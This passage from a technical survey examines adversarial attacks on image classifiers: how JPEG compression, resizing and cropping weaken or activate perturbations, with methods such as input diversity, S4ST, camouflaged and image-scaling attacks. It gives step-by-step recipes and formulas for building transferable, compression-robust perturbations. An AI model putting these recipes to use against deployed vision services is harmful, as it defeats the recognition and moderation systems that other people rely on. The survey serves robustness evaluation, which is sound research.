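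JPEG can also defeat attacks for reasons other than their use of fine patterns. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tried to make pictures of cats pass as dogs, and counted an image as surviving if JPEG reduced the attack's confidence by less than 0.05. Confidence fell only slightly for the vast majority of images made by ECLIPSE, which uses a DenseNet-201 surrogate. Very few images survived from SimBA and SimBA-DCT, which search by querying the victim model. SimBA-DCT builds its perturbation from cosine patterns like those in JPEG, so using such patterns was evidently not enough. Both methods probably did poorly because they can stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves little margin for JPEG to reduce the attack's confidence.

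For ordinary image classifiers, it is therefore uncertain how much JPEG compression reduces transfer. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests five defences, but not JPEG compression. A perturbation may only narrowly fool the victim, which would make compression more damaging there than on the surrogate. But compression also causes errors on clean photographs, which can raise the apparent transfer rate.

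### Attacks that anticipate JPEG

An attacker who expects compression can include it when computing the gradient. The obstacle is rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient carries no information about what JPEG will do. Shin and Song replaced it with

$$\text{round}(x) + \big(x-\text{round}(x)\big)^3,$$

which differs from true rounding by at most 0.125 and has a useful slope between whole numbers. Fardin and colleagues instead keep exact rounding when computing the image, but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient.

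*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) found that earlier differentiable approximations of JPEG omitted some of the clipping and rounding in a real encoder. Including these steps brought the output 3.47 decibels closer to that of OpenCV, a standard image library, which is about a third less error. With strong compression, the improvement was up to 9.51 decibels.

Shin and Song tested targeted I-FGSM images, which succeed only if the network classifies them as one chosen class out of 1,000. The perturbation budget was 7 levels. The table gives success rates in percent.

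| Source of the gradients | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Network behind JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| All four conditions combined | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

Images made for quality 25 almost never worked without JPEG, so some of them became adversarial only through compression. Images made for milder compression depended on it less. With a budget of 9 levels, images made for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that quality and 72.3% without JPEG. Combining all four conditions largely removed this dependence but required a slightly larger perturbation.

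Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, had also reported that images made through a JPEG approximation fail when JPEG is left out. They gave no figure for this. Their approximation only averaged neighbouring pixels, over 3 by 3 squares for brightness and 6 by 6 for colour. It barely helped against real JPEG, raising targeted success on Inception-v3 from 20.4% to 20.5% at quality 80.

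Untargeted images made through the approximation succeeded 99.2% of the time at quality 80. Such mild compression seems unlikely to make the difference between near-certain success and failure, so the claim may concern only the targeted images. Addad and colleagues do give figures for images made for a simpler 3-by-3 averaging filter, which succeeded 95.4% of the time with the filter and 3.2% without it. Their evidence is therefore stronger for blurring than for JPEG, where Shin and Song's 1.3% is the better figure to cite.

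Some attacks are designed to survive JPEG compression without simulating the encoder. In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) shrink and re-enlarge the image during the attack, which smooths away fine patterns. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) instead imitates a particular service by uploading adversarial images to learn which quality settings the service applies, then training through a differentiable JPEG layer.

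Adapting an attack to JPEG compression does not always restore its full strength. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that control robots, using a visible patch instead of a faint perturbation. JPEG at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, and including compression in the attack raised it only to 28.7%.

### Reporting a JPEG test

Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to save adversarial images as PNG or JPEG. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also treats .png and .jpg together as 8-bit formats that force an attacker to round, and *DMS* groups both under integer storage, though it notes that JPEG is lossy. Both formats produce 8-bit pixels when decoded, but a protocol that allows either one can permit very different success rates. In the first row of Shin and Song's targeted results, the attack succeeds 99.2% of the time without JPEG, when the input is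 already limited to 8-bit values as it would be in a PNG. The same images succeed 9.6% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 75.

An attacker who can choose the file format will upload a PNG to avoid the extra loss from JPEG. JPEG matters when the service accepts only that format or recompresses uploads. PNG is therefore the natural format for the main file evaluation, with JPEG as a separate condition. Success against one kind of quantization is a poor guide to success against another. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), an attack on CIFAR-10 images succeeded 65.4% of the time against JPEG but 45.2% against a reduction in pixel levels.

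A usable description would be "rounded to whole levels, then saved at 224 by 224 pixels with OpenCV, quality 75, 4:2:0 subsampling". The encoder and its version matter because the same quality number may select different quantization tables in different software. Subsampling is listed separately because it can remove colour changes even at quality 100. Image size matters because resizing changes which patterns fall into each block. Testing at several qualities helps avoid being misled by a jump like the checkerboard's between 73 and 75.

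Clean photographs should go through the same compression. On Shin and Song's ResNet-50, JPEG at quality 75 reduced clean accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A transfer rate computed over all images would count that loss as attack success.

The description should also state whether images were compressed before or after they were perturbed. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compresses images first, so its results describe attacks on compressed photographs, not whether a perturbation survives being saved. Its comparison of ordinary and compressed images also needs care, because it describes the budgets as identical across settings but lists FGSM defaults of 0.01 for ordinary images and 0.02 for compressed ones.

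Finally, the evaluator has to say which image the perturbation budget applies to. It applies to the upload if the service compresses the image, but should apply to the decoded file if the attacker saves the JPEG. Compression can push individual pixels over the budget, as it did when the checkerboard of 4 levels grew to 12. Comparing the decoded file with the clean photograph saved at the same settings separates the perturbation from the distortion that JPEG causes by itself.

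## Resizing and cropping at the victim's input

Even if the attacker's file stores a perturbation exactly, the victim's pipeline usually changes it before it reaches the network, by resizing the image and keeping only its centre.

### Resizing as a weighted average

Each pixel in a resized image is a weighted sum of pixels in the old one. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, sets out the calculation for a single row. If s is the new width divided by the old width, output pixel n corresponds to the point G[n] in the old row, and its value is

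$$I_s[n]=\sum_m K(G[n]-m)\,I[m],\qquad G[n]=\frac{n}{s}+\frac12\left(\frac1s-1\right).$$

The filter K gives each old pixel m a weight that depends on its distance from that point. The weights add up to 1, so a perturbation that raises every pixel by 8 levels still does so after resizing. To resize a whole image, the software applies the same calculation to rows and columns.

The nearest-neighbour filter gives all the weight to the closest input pixel. Bilinear weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of one pixel, so the filter uses up to four input pixels for each output pixel. A bicubic filter uses up to sixteen and gives some of the outer ones small negative weights.

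These widths work well for enlarging. But when an image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, a bilinear filter of this size uses only 4 of every 64 original pixels. Fine detail in those pixels can then produce coarse patterns that weren't in the original, which is called aliasing. Anti-aliasing reduces this by widening the filter in proportion to the reduction, so that the skipped pixels also contribute.

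Resizing is linear, so a resized adversarial image equals the resized photograph plus the resized perturbation, apart from any final rounding or clipping. We can therefore study the perturbation on its own. Consider two patterns of +8 and −8 levels, the one-pixel checkerboard described earlier and a pattern of 2 by 2 blocks. If the pipeline halves the width and height by averaging each group of four pixels, the checkerboard cancels to zero, but each block keeps its value because (8 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 8.

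The table gives the results for this and other filters, away from the edges of the pattern, when the blocks line up with the groups of four. The bicubic filter is the standard version.

| Filter | Weights along one row | Checkerboard becomes | Blocks become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | a flat shift of +8 or −8 | ±8 |
| Box, also called area | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | ±8 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | ±8 |
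| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 0 | ±2 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 0 | ±12.5 |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | eight weights | 0 | ±3.8 |

Anti-aliasing weakens the blocks because its wider filter mixes in neighbours of the opposite sign. The fixed-width bicubic filter gives those neighbours negative weights, which strengthens the pattern. The result also depends on the blocks' position, since the box filter would cancel them completely if they moved one pixel sideways.

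*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026), which studies preprocessing in models that accept both images and text, confirms part of this with real software. At a twofold reduction, images that differed by an alternating pattern of +1 and −1 produced identical outputs under box, area and fixed-width bilinear resizing. But exact halving is unusual in practice. The model's software would not reduce any of the study's 200 natural images by a whole-number factor. At other ratios, the output points fall at varying distances from the original pixels, so the filter weakens a checkerboard by different amounts across the image.

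### Why the same filter differs between libraries

Filters with the same name may handle anti-aliasing differently across libraries. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank an image of a circle by a factor of eight. PIL (now Pillow) widened its bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters to match the reduction. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow kept the filter width fixed by default, and their circles showed severe aliasing.

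Some of these libraries can also anti-alias. Shocher tested PyTorch with its anti-aliasing option turned on, and OpenCV has a separate area mode that averages over all the pixels. A description such as "bilinear, PyTorch" is therefore incomplete without the anti-aliasing setting and the software version.

In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how such differences affect clean accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on images resized with Pillow's bilinear filter, then tested the same weights with six resizing methods, each followed by the usual 224-pixel crop.

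| Filter used in testing | Pillow | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| Bicubic | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| Nearest | 72.2% | 72.1% |

Switching from Pillow to OpenCV lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with the bilinear filter and 2.4 with the bicubic one. But a different pretrained ResNet-50 scored 78.0% with OpenCV's bilinear filter and 77.4% with Pillow's. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on the weights, so an evaluator cannot correct for the wrong library by adding a fixed number of points.

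Even nearest-neighbour resizing can differ between libraries, because they may choose different pixels when two are equally close. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced a synthetic 6 by 6 image to 3 by 3, and the result was entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. A fine perturbation could likewise brighten the image uniformly in one library and darken it uniformly in the other.

An attack with little margin is especially sensitive to these details. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes a contest entry that made 299-pixel images for models with various input sizes. The official examples resized images with PIL's bilinear filter, but the resizing function in TensorFlow 1.13 and earlier behaved differently. This mismatch lowered the attack's success rate when it stopped as soon as an image fooled the models in its own simulation.

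The number of resizing steps can also change the predicted label. Shocher reduced 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, both directly and in five steps, and compared the labels that a ResNet-18 gave to three overlapping 224-pixel crops of each result. The labels differed for 6.0% of crops with Pillow's bicubic filter and 28.7% with OpenCV's. Random noise as large as the resizing differences changed at least as many labels with both filters, so the network was not unusually sensitive to resizing errors. Still, resizing a photograph before the attack and again at the victim's input is not equivalent to resizing it once.

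Libraries differ mainly when they shrink an image, because anti-aliasing widens the filter only for shrinking. The choice of library therefore matters more for a 500-pixel-wide photograph that the victim shrinks than for a 224-pixel adversarial image that it enlarges to 256.

### What the centre crop removes

With the older ResNet-50 weights in PyTorch, a 224-pixel adversarial image grows to 256 pixels before the pipeline crops it back to 224. The crop keeps

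$$\left(\frac{224}{256}\right)^2\approx 77\%$$

of the area. On the attacker's original image, this is the central square of 196 by 196 pixels. Whatever the attacker put in the outer 14 pixels on each side never reaches the network. The newer weights use a 232-pixel resize, which keeps 93% of the area.

Cropping away 23% of the area may not remove 23% of the successes, because the perturbation left in the middle may be enough to fool the victim, particularly if the object is there. The crop also removes part of the photograph's background, which can change the victim's answer even without an attack.

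Resizing weakens the perturbation that remains, because the bilinear filter averages neighbouring changes of opposite sign even when it enlarges the image. Enlarging from 224 to 256 pixels reduces a checkerboard perturbation of 8 levels to a root-mean-square (RMS) size of about 2.6 levels. If every pixel instead changes by +8 or −8 at random, the RMS size falls to about 5.3 levels.

In face recognition, the choice of crop can matter far more than the choice of filter. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, used the same recognition network for the attack and the test, so the experiment is close to a same-weights control. They altered 3,000 portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to stop the network from matching them to other pictures of the same person. A separate face detector sets the crop before recognition.

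When the attack and the test used the same face detector, success was 99 or 100%. When one used MediaPipe's detector and the other used OpenCV's, the LowKey attack's success fell to 22%. Other pairs of detectors were almost interchangeable, and LowKey still succeeded 99% of the time with MTCNN and RetinaFace. Switching among nearest, bilinear, bicubic and area resizing had little effect by comparison. Face detectors can place their crops quite differently, so the losses from mismatched detectors are probably larger than those from a fixed centre crop. The attacks computed their gradients through a crop and a resize, which may have made them less sensitive to the choice of resizing filter.

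### What official preprocessing changed in TA-Bench

The most direct evidence for ordinary classifiers is the TA-Bench comparison described earlier, which used I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50. Restoring the victims' official preprocessing lowered average attack success from 13.84% to 12.21%, a relative drop of about an eighth. Li and colleagues report similar results with other surrogates and attacks.

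The average covers nine victims, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention), so it could hide large differences between them. It would be the same whether every victim gained 1.63 points of accuracy or one gained 14.7 points and the other eight did not change. It is also a net figure, so preprocessing may have stopped more than an eighth of the successful images from working while turning some failures into successes. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare each image's results under both conditions.

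The comparison does not show which operation caused the loss, because official preprocessing combines resizing with cropping and the details vary between models. For a ResNet-50 victim, enlarging the image weakens fine patterns but also makes the remaining patterns larger relative to the network's filters, and cropping removes the border. Separating the effects of resizing and cropping would require testing each alone.

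A loss of an eighth is modest, given that the resize alone can remove a third of a random pattern's RMS size. This may be because the parts of the perturbation that transfer are coarser than random noise, or because the images that fooled a victim did so with some margin.

The choice of attack matters much more. With the same surrogate and official preprocessing, a combined attack that includes random resizing raised average success to 64.3%, more than 50 points above I-FGSM. But the benchmark's three best combinations of optimizer and image transformations differ by only 0.04 points when averaged over all surrogates, so a preprocessing change of 1.63 points in one of the tests could reorder them.

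### Victims with other native sizes

Victims also differ in native size, the image size a network is designed or configured for. It is commonly 224 pixels, but Inception-v3 uses 299 and some vision transformers use 384. If a surrogate and a victim have different native sizes, the attacker's image must be altered to fit at least one of them.

The table shows how bilinear resizing alone affects two perturbations that start at 8 levels. "Random signs" means each pixel independently changes by +8 or −8.

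| Resize, in pixels | Filter | RMS size of checkerboard | RMS size of random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 to 299 | Bilinear | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 224 to 384 | Bilinear | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 299 to 224 | Bilinear, fixed width | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 299 to 224 | Bilinear, anti-aliased | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 384 to 224 | Bilinear, fixed width | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 384 to 224 | Bilinear, anti-aliased | less than 0.1 | 3.1 |

With a fixed-width filter, enlarging and shrinking reduce these patterns by about the same amount. Shrinking with anti-aliasing reduces them more, especially the checkerboard. Enlarging also spreads each change over more pixels, which makes a fine pattern coarser, and RMS size doesn't capture this. A smooth perturbation keeps most of its size whether the image is enlarged or shrunk.

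*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measured transfer between 306 ordered pairs of ImageNet models and found that resizing the adversarial images lowered transfer significantly. The study therefore cropped images for victims with smaller inputs and added a white border for victims with larger ones. This preserves the pixel values that the victim receives, but cropping discards part of the perturbation, and a white border makes the photograph look unlike the training images.

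Cropping or padding can be sensible when comparing architectures, if clean photographs go through the same steps. However, the results do not predict what happens to an uploaded file, because a deployed classifier will normally resize the image.

### Changing the resolution while keeping the weights

Experiments that hold the weights fixed can show the effect of resolution more clearly. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked networks at 299 pixels, then tested the same weights behind a defence. The defence enlarges each image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then adds black borders at random to bring it to 331 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

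| Images | Inception-v3, no defence | Inception-v3, resized and padded | ResNet-v2-101, no defence | ResNet-v2-101, resized and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| FGSM, 2 levels | 66.8 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 28.2 |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 67.0 | 47.6 | 79.6 | 53.9 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 1.7 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 3.1 | 100 | 2.9 |

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest successful change, and after this mild resizing and padding their images caused hardly more errors than clean ones. FGSM kept much more of its success, particularly with the larger budget. Strong iterative attacks can do even better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, PGD images with a budget of 16 levels had a 98.2% success rate against random resizing and padding. Iterative attacks are therefore not all fragile, and how well they survive resizing depends on the margin by which their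 images fool the model rather than on the number of steps.

The padding in this defence also moves the image, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. Xie and colleagues addressed this in a narrower test that changed the enlarged size from 330 to 331 pixels, and found that even this one-pixel difference could disrupt the perturbations.

Resizing can weaken adversarial images even when they are returned to the correct size. *CAAD 2018* (2018) enlarged 299-pixel adversarial images to 399 pixels, shrank them to 199 and returned them to 299. Every attack became less successful on Inception-v3, the network used to make the images, and success fell most for those made by a trained generator.

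*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested both directions on DeepLab v2, a network that labels every pixel in an image. The researchers ran the network at 50%, 75% and 100% of the image's size, with an attack budget of 8 levels. They reported the share of its clean performance that remained under attack, so a higher number means a weaker attack.

Under an iterative attack computed at the 75% scale, the network kept 17.9% of its performance at that scale but 92.0% at the 50% scale. Under one computed at 50%, it kept 18.0% at 50% and 99.5% at 75%. FGSM lost less of its effect when the scale changed, but it also worked best at its original scale. The study attributes the effectiveness of random resizing to convolutional networks' lack of scale invariance, since they respond differently to the same pattern at different sizes. A perturbation can therefore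 fail after resizing even if it keeps most of its strength.

Resolution also changes a network's own accuracy and robustness, so two tests of the same weights can measure different levels of robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained networks at input resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels without changing the weights. A higher resolution significantly improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The paper attacked each network directly at each resolution, so the result doesn't predict whether a transfer rate would rise or fall.

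An evaluator also has to state the resolution at which the perturbation budget applies. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) used a vision transformer to recognize images outside its training categories. The photographs measured 32 by 32 pixels, but the network took inputs of up to 384 by 384. Attacking the small image before enlargement was harder than attacking the enlarged one. Under the same limit per pixel, an attacker who can change the 384-pixel image controls 144 times as many values as one who has to upload the 32-pixel image, and can create patterns that no enlarged 32-pixel image could contain.

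### Images that become harmful after resizing

In all these cases, resizing tends to weaken a perturbation made for another scale. An attacker can also design an image to take advantage of the resize. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described a downscaling attack in which a person sees one picture at full size and the classifier receives a different one after the image shrinks. The attacker starts with a harmless source image S and chooses a target image T. They then look for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

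$$\min_\Delta\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{resize}(S+\Delta)\approx T.$$

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the vulnerability to scaling algorithms that weight pixels unequally. In an eightfold reduction, for example, a fixed-width bilinear filter uses only one pixel in sixteen, so an attacker can embed the target image by changing only those pixels. Area averaging makes this much harder because every pixel contributes, and the attacker would have to alter much more of the visible picture.

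Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing step, not the classifier's weights. If the resized image shows a cat, a classifier that outputs "cat" is working correctly, even if the uploaded picture looked like a dog. The attacks are also not bound by the usual L∞ budget, so they may change a few pixels by a large amount. A scaling attack's success rate therefore measures a flaw in the pipeline and should not count as evidence of adversarial transfer between networks.

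*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes a defence that enlarges the reduced image again and compares it with the upload. A large difference suggests that the upload contained a hidden picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that only some popular machine learning platforms are vulnerable with their default settings.

*CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), short for camouflaged adversarial attack, is closer to an ordinary transfer attack. It makes images of 448 by 448 pixels with a total perturbation budget of 16 levels. Each image looks the same to a person before and after processing, but many networks classify it correctly before processing and incorrectly afterward. The method combines a mostly coarse perturbation, which fools the classifier, with a mostly fine one, which hides the effect of the first. Scaling and JPEG compression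 remove much of the fine perturbation and leave the coarse one active.

Zou and colleagues train a generator on a surrogate to make the coarse perturbation, varying the image size from 400 to 500 pixels and the JPEG quality from 20 to 80. A second stage adds the camouflage over 100 steps. It brings the surrogate's internal response to the unprocessed image closer to its response to the clean photograph, while trying to keep the processed image adversarial.

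After processing, the images fooled robust models 96.3% of the time on average. Before processing, adversarially trained models still gave the correct label to more than 84% of them. Feeding the finished 448-pixel array straight into such a network would therefore suggest a success rate below 16%. Tensor evaluation greatly understates this attack's success because it skips the processing that activates the attack.

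The two averages cover different sets of models, so they are not an exact before-and-after comparison. The 84% comes from three adversarially trained models, while the group of eight that Zou and colleagues call robust also includes four models without adversarial training. The camouflage was weaker on nine normally trained models, averaging just over 63% correct before processing.

The 96.3% also includes any errors that scaling and compression would cause on clean photographs. Zou and colleagues report that CAA beats the best earlier attack by 13.5%, but they define CAA's success rate on processed images and the other attacks' success rates on ordinary adversarial images. Part of the difference may therefore come from the processing. A fairer comparison would put clean photographs and every attack's images through the same processing.

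The experiments suggest that most of the attack's strength comes from the coarse perturbation. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the first stage alone had an average success rate of 92.8%, but only 7.2% of its images received the correct label in the camouflage test. Ten steps of the second stage raised that share to 37.2% and lowered attack success to 91.6%. Scaling and compression worked best together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. Success changed little when the test used other interpolation filters, image sizes or JPEG qualities.

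Zou and colleagues also sent 100 images from each attack to image recognition services run by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. They counted an attack as successful if the correct label was missing from the service's top five answers, and CAA had the highest success rate on all three services. The camouflage is useful to an attacker only if a system checks the full-size image before processing it. If the system instead checks the same resized and compressed image that the classifier uses, the perturbation is already active in the image being checked.

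## Choosing the surrogate's resolution and transformations

The attacker chooses the image size at which to compute the perturbation and can vary it during the attack, but does not control how the victim resizes and crops the image.

### The size at which the attacker works

Li and colleagues recommend resizing each photograph to the surrogate's default input size without cropping it, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's pipeline and so cannot copy it. Without the crop, the perturbation also covers the whole picture, including any border that the victim keeps.

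The attacker still has to choose which image to upload. Suppose they squeeze the 500 by 375 photograph from the first section into a 224-pixel square for a ResNet-50 surrogate. If they upload the square, a victim with the older PyTorch weights stretches the perturbation by a seventh in both directions and keeps 77% of its area, as before.

If the attacker resizes the image back to 500 by 375 before uploading it, the same victim reduces it to 341 by 256 before cropping. The perturbation is then 52% wider but only 14% taller than in the version that fooled the surrogate, and the crop keeps 57% of it. This second upload looks more natural because the photograph has its original proportions, but it is a harder test of the same attack. A report should say which upload the evaluator used.

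### Enlarging a perturbation and checking its budget

Some attacks deliberately compute a perturbation at low resolution and then enlarge it. *AdvFlow* (2020) shrinks ImageNet photographs, computes the perturbation at the lower resolution, enlarges it with a bilinear filter and adds it to the original. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and copies each value into a 7 by 7 block to reach 224 by 224 pixels. Both attacks search by querying the victim, and the lower resolution gives them fewer values to search over. The second attack searches over 3,072 values instead of 150,528.

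An attacker who works this way should enlarge only the perturbation, as these two attacks do, because enlarging the whole adversarial image would also blur the photograph. Next to a sharp edge, the blur alone could change a pixel by dozens of levels, far more than a budget of 8 allows.

Even when the attacker enlarges only the perturbation, its size can change:

- Nearest-neighbour copying leaves the largest change at 8 levels. But each value now appears 49 times in the 7 by 7 example, so the L2 norm is seven times as large.
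- A bilinear filter has only positive weights, so it can't exceed 8 levels. It often falls short, and the attacker then uses less than the full budget.
- A bicubic filter can exceed the budget. Enlarging the earlier pattern of 2 by 2 blocks can raise it from 8 to 12.5 levels, just as halving it did.

The attacker therefore has to clip the enlarged perturbation to the budget, add it to the photograph, limit the resulting pixel values to the range 0 to 255, and round them. Each of these steps can weaken the attack, so the attacker needs to test the finished file on the surrogate again.

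The attacker can also avoid enlarging the perturbation by keeping it at 500 by 375 throughout and treating the resize as the surrogate's first layer. Resizing is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient can be backpropagated through it to the full-size pixels. Clipping after each step then applies the budget to the image the attacker will upload.

### Input diversity

The random resizing and padding that served as a defence in the previous section can also strengthen an attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, added it to I-FGSM. Each step of their attack on a 299-pixel image works as follows:

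1. With probability p, enlarge the current image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels, then pad it with zeros to 330 pixels, placing it at random inside the border. Otherwise, leave it alone.
2. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result.
3. Pass the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the 299-pixel image.
4. Move each pixel value one small step along the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to the budget.

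In symbols,

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\text{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv};p),y)\big)\Big\},$$

where T is the random transformation. The border exists only inside the calculation, so the finished image has no padding. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary I-FGSM.

Xie and colleagues used p = 0.5, a budget of 15 levels and 5,000 photographs that every network classified correctly. The table gives their success rates, in percent, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

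| Attack | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 47.9 |

Input diversity more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer to all three victims without reducing its success on the surrogate. Adversarially trained victims remained hard to fool, and success on one of them rose only from 3.3% to 5.5%. Xie and colleagues compare the method to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images so that it doesn't memorize their details. Input diversity similarly keeps the attack from relying on details of the surrogate that matter only at one exact size and position.

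### Averaging over transformations

Expectation over transformations is an older and more general method. It looks for a perturbation that works on average over a whole set of transformations, such as every resize and crop that the attacker considers likely. At each step, the attacker draws m transformations $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and averages their gradients:

$$g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(t_i(x^{adv}),y).$$

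According to Xie and colleagues, expectation over transformation assumes full access to the model and is meant to keep the image adversarial under transformations, while input diversity uses a single random draw per step and is meant to improve transfer. In practice the two overlap, because MI-FGSM adds up gradients from successive steps and so, with input diversity, already averages over several random sizes.

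The choice of transformations depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who expects a ResNet-50 that uses PyTorch's pipeline could randomly resize images to between 232 and 256 pixels, then crop them to 224. If the service recompresses uploads, the attacker could also add a differentiable version of JPEG.

Averaging m gradients multiplies the computation in each step by m, so a fair comparison should use the same number of gradient calculations for every attack. Li and colleagues tested three attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image, but whose inventors had credited their success to other ideas. Simple baselines with the same alterations and the same number of gradient calculations did better. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks may have worked because of the averaging and the altered copies rather than those ideas.

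### Using a much wider range of scales

Input diversity changes the image's size by at most about a tenth. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) changes the scale much more. With probability 0.9, the attack draws a scale factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. If the factor is below 1, it shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size. If the factor is above 1, it crops a random square and enlarges that to the original size, which avoids the extra computation of running the surrogate on a larger image. The full method also flips the image or changes its colours at random, and divides it into six blocks that it scales separately.

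The test was a targeted attack from a ResNet-50 on 14 victim models, with a budget of 16 levels and 900 steps. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones.

| Transformation during the attack | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Input diversity, usual settings | 22.4% |
| Input diversity, adjusted settings | 36.6% |
| S4ST, scaling only | 58.2% |
| S4ST, scaling with flips and colour changes | 76.8% |
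| S4ST, full method | 83.0% |

Scaling alone accounts for about 36 of the 61 points between 22.4% and 83.0%, and flips, colours and blocks account for the rest. Input diversity also improved considerably with different settings, so part of its disadvantage came from the narrow range of settings that researchers normally use.

Adding transformations doesn't always strengthen an attack. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues' strongest combined attack reduced the victims' average accuracy to 42.4%. Adding copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values raised that to 43.1%, and mixing in other photographs as well raised it to 44.1%. They suggest that the altered images had become too unlike real ones.

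### Two explanations for the same gain

Suppose I-FGSM fools a victim 20% of the time and input diversity raises this to 35%. The victim's resize may have destroyed some of the original perturbations, while the new ones survive it. Or the original perturbations may have reached the victim intact but failed because they exploited some peculiarity of the surrogate, and random resizing pushed the attack towards features that both networks use. These two effects can't be separated from the transfer rate alone.

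*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that the two explanations are closely connected. Resizing and padding an adversarial image lowers its loss, which helps a defender. An attacker who optimizes the image to raise its loss after the same resizing and padding gets an image that can withstand the defence and also transfers better.

The original input diversity experiment favours shared features as the explanation for improved transfer. Xie and colleagues resized all their photographs to 299 pixels before the attack and describe no resizing afterwards. Transfer more than doubled, and if the victim models received those arrays unchanged, robustness to later resizing can't explain the gain.

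To look for shared features directly, Liu, Peng and colleagues took 1,000 images and found, for each one, the 100 images that a network represents most similarly. They then measured how much the surrogate's list overlapped with the victims' lists. The overlap was 42% on clean photographs but fell to 12% on adversarial images made without random transformations, close to the 10% expected by chance. The transformations that produced the best transfer kept the overlap higher during the attack.

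They attribute this shared structure partly to training. Most image classifiers train on random crops that contain 8% to 100% of a photograph and are resized to a fixed size, so they all learn to recognize objects at many scales. To test the idea, Liu, Peng and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained with the usual random crops, one trained with a narrower range of crops, and one trained with only a fixed resize and centre crop. As the range narrowed, the networks became worse surrogates for attacks that use transformations, and harder to fool as victims.

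This is roughly the reverse of a same-weights control, because it tests what the attack exploits by changing how the weights were trained. But accuracy also fell, from 76.1% with the usual crops to 69.0% without them. A less accurate network may be a worse surrogate, and it may also be harder to steer towards a chosen class that it recognizes less reliably. Scaling remained the best kind of transformation even for the network trained without random crops, so training with random crops can't be the whole explanation. Liu, Peng and colleagues point to the photographs themselves, which show objects at many sizes.

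Both causes can also operate at once. S4ST never simulates JPEG compression, yet its images kept a high success rate after compression strong enough to reduce the victims' accuracy on clean photographs. A perturbation built from features that many networks recognize may survive compression better.

### When input diversity weakens an attack

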